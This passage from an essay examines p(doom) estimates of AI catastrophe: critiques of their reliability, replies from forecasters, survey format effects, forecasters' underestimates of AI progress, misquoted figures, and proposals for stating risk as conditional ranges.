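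A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people to report the high end of what they believe. For example, someone who considers 0.01% and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. But this person should also use 0.5% for a bet, so reporting it isn't really an exaggeration.

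Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence of bias in who makes the forecasts. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

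### Replies from forecasters

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a person can have a degree of belief about any event, however unusual. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular estimates have too little evidence behind them.

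Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) gives a more practical reply. Hickman worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, which asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. On 15 December its forecasters put the chance at 34%, while *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. The forecast reached 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

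Narayanan and Kapoor had given as one reason for distrust that a repeat of the 2022 tournament would probably produce different numbers. Hickman thinks estimates should change as evidence comes in, and the Ukraine forecasts show how useful that can be. But the forecasters could learn from many past invasions, so those forecasts don't show that the same people could forecast extinction.

Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader commenting on their essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The essay recommends policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is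 high. Better forecasts wouldn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, which Huw Price's rule would put on people who want to ignore the danger rather than on those who want restrictions.

Stating probabilities as numbers lets other people check whether they are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These three beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of the attack followed by the catastrophe is 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's estimate for a catastrophe of any origin. Hickman doesn't mention the problem, so even professionals can make mistakes with very small probabilities. Nobody could have found this mistake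 if the person had only called the risk "remote".

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers depended greatly on the format of the question. They first asked for percentages, then in a follow-up survey asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X".

| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Difference |
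|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The second version came with ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). In their second set of answers, the graduates rated AI wiping out humanity a third as likely as a newborn becoming president.

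The organisers changed both the answer format and the examples, so the results don't show which mattered more. Many people probably meant "possible, but very unlikely", which they might put at 2% on a percentage scale but at one in many millions after seeing examples about lightning strikes and presidents. A better test would add two groups, one given percentages with examples of rare events and the other given "1 in X" with examples of common events.

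The public's percentages are close to worthless as measurements of what people believe. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, because many experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament offers some support for this, since both groups' medians for extinction by AI before 2030 were far below 1%, so neither group felt restricted to whole percentages. But the effect on the graduates was so large that experts could be far less sensitive to the format and still change their answers tenfold.

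### Forecasters expected slower progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and most of the recent ones were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 tournament's predictions with what happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

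| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups of forecasters greatly overestimated how far the price of green hydrogen would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology.

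The pattern continued after 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

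Forecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance, superforecasters more than experts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the second time how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. The superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 points in nine months and the experts' by 0.20. Their new forecasts of AI progress already looked too slow. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed in May, a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

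The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did much better. Most were recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for the year's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning research, but less accurate about AI's effects outside such tests. Three leading AI companies together earned almost twice as much as the forecasters expected, and the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem was less than a third of their forecast.

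Worried people do not seem to understand AI better than others do, so their p(doom) figures don't deserve more trust on that basis. Epoch AI found that the members of this group who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk.

The errors do matter for anyone whose p(doom) was low because they thought powerful AI was a long way off. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would be powerful enough by 2050 to cause a catastrophe, and a 2% chance that it would cause one if it was, for a total of 0.4%. If recent progress convinces the forecaster to raise the first figure to 80%, the total quadruples to 1.6%, which is still far below Hubinger's 10%. To reach 10%, the forecaster would also have to raise the 2%, perhaps because faster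 progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Scores on mathematics tests are poor evidence of how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Waiting won't help much to show which forecast is right. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If humanity is still here after ten years, the second person will have given that outcome a higher probability, but only by a factor of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should then give the second person about a 53% chance of having been right.

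### How figures change when people repeat them

At an event in September 2025, the Axios journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said, "I really hate that term". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". He didn't specify an outcome or a deadline. The article defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, so readers could easily assume that his 25% referred to that.

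A year later the Forecasting Research Institute, which writes forecasting questions, wrote that Amodei had estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades", and linked to that article. Windows Central described the figure as the chance of "AI dooming us all", although the web address of its article connects the same 25% with job losses. Mass unemployment or a permanent dictatorship might also count as things going really badly, even if humanity survived.

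Hubinger was more precise in September 2026, when he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few sentences later called this the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over the decade would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Shendruk may have confused Hubinger's deadline with Jacob Coxon's, which was the end of the decade.

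Hinton's figure went through a similar change. Amadori and colleagues took 50% from a list on Wikipedia and presented it as his estimate of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. That figure is close to his independent impression, but he gives 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions. People who repeated these estimates kept the number and the name but often left out the details needed to interpret them.

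### Does exchanging numbers help?

Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people should drop the term because it hides several separate disagreements, including whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Two people who both give a p(doom) of 30% might disagree about all of these.

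*In partial defence of p(doom)*, another forum post, presents asking for the number as a quick way to find out what to discuss. If an employee of an AI company answers 80%, the author can go straight to discussing what someone in that job should do. If the answer is below 1%, the author assumes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments. That assumption is unsafe, since the median superforecaster gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance after months of debating those arguments. The question can still reveal a large disagreement quickly. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, which helped listeners understand why they wanted such different laws.

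King would rather tell a general audience that AI is risky and that companies are gambling with people's lives than give a probability. He thinks most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that combining them with a strange claim about AI makes both easier to dismiss. But "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer than a number, because it could describe someone who fears for their job or someone who expects AI to kill them. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted the same expressions of likelihood very differently. Researchers who analysed 764,448 geopolitical forecasts found that numbers provided more useful information than words such as "likely", although those forecasts concerned events whose outcomes were soon known.

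People misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that term for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. According to Axios, people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders think of a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The best defence of vague words is that listeners know they are vague and may ask what the speaker means, whereas "40%" seems to need no explanation.

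In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) doubts that the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He describes a large mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government couldn't tell from an accurate p(doom) of 10% whether to guard against engineered viruses, automated AI research or gradual disempowerment. Hickman would agree that forecasts can't replace thinking about scenarios. The most useful forecasts assign a probability to each scenario, which a single p(doom) doesn't do.

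King complains that a high p(doom) has become a way for people to show which group they belong to, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor. One commenter replied to King that believing AI might kill everyone shows this far more clearly than using the term "p(doom)" does, so avoiding the term would change little. Anonymous surveys are a better remedy because respondents can't use their answers to impress friends, though anonymity doesn't remove the effect of having heard the same arguments from those friends for years.

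Others suspect that the figures are advertising, as some readers did when Hubinger posted his weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction also draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as fraud with fake videos, and from the companies that profit from it. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Yudkowsky warned about extinction long before there was a large AI industry to promote, and Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. The complaint about distraction is stronger because governments have limited time, but some measures, such as independent testing, could reduce both kinds of harm.

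A p(doom) can also affect the outcome it predicts. People who hear 80% as a fixed fact may give up, while people who hear it as a warning may act and make the forecast wrong. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* compared the first reaction to treating the figure as a physical constant, when effective international regulation might make the risk much lower. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hopes for the second reaction. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to unite against it.

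People who state a probability can avoid some of this confusion by saying what response to the risk it assumes. An ordinary person's choices hardly change the risk, so they can forecast AI much as they would the weather, but a president's forecast depends partly on what the president decides to do. Paul Christiano's two estimates for an AI takeover, one with efforts to prevent it and one without, are much more useful to a president than a single figure.

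### Better ways to state the risk

Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). There is more agreement about how to state one. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel a defined outcome and a fixed date, and asks separately about slow and rapid progress. Forecasters could do the same for an intelligence explosion if they first agreed on a definition. For example, they could say an explosion has begun if AI progress reaches five times its 2024 pace for a full year without a matching increase in computer chips.

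Each probability can also be a range. The following figures are invented.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion begins before 2035 | 30% | 60% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 if it does | 5% | 30% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 if it doesn't | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 overall | 2.2% | 20% |

The low total is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, and the high total is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%. Someone who would have said "about 9%" can instead show that they consider both 3% and 15% reasonable, and which beliefs would lead to each.

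Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages can mislead when the probabilities in a calculation are very uncertain. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 20%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. The average is about 7%, yet there is a two in three chance the risk is 1% or less. The average is still the right figure for a decision that can't wait, but the range shows how much a government could gain by waiting for better evidence or paying for research to provide it.

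Some decisions need a more precise estimate than others. A government might decide in advance to require outside tests of new AI systems if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, and to halt the most advanced training if it is above 10%. Where to set these thresholds depends on each measure's drawbacks, how well it would work and how much risk people are willing to accept. With the invented figures above, the whole range is over 1%, so the government can require tests without settling whether the risk is 3% or 15%. But the range includes 10%, so the government needs to know more before deciding on a halt.

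The breakdown also suggests what to study first. With the other two inputs at the middle of their ranges, varying the chance of an explosion across its range moves the total between about 7% and 12%, while varying the chance of catastrophe given an explosion moves it between about 4% and 15%. In this example, the government would learn more by studying whether people could keep control during an explosion than by predicting whether one will happen.

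Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that every input is a guess. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and to focus on outcomes people can check within a few years, such as AI's effects on jobs. Someone who expects an explosion before 2035 could state now how fast AI progress should be in 2028 if they are right. Comparing that prediction with actual progress would test the first row of the table, but the two conditional risks would still be much harder to check.
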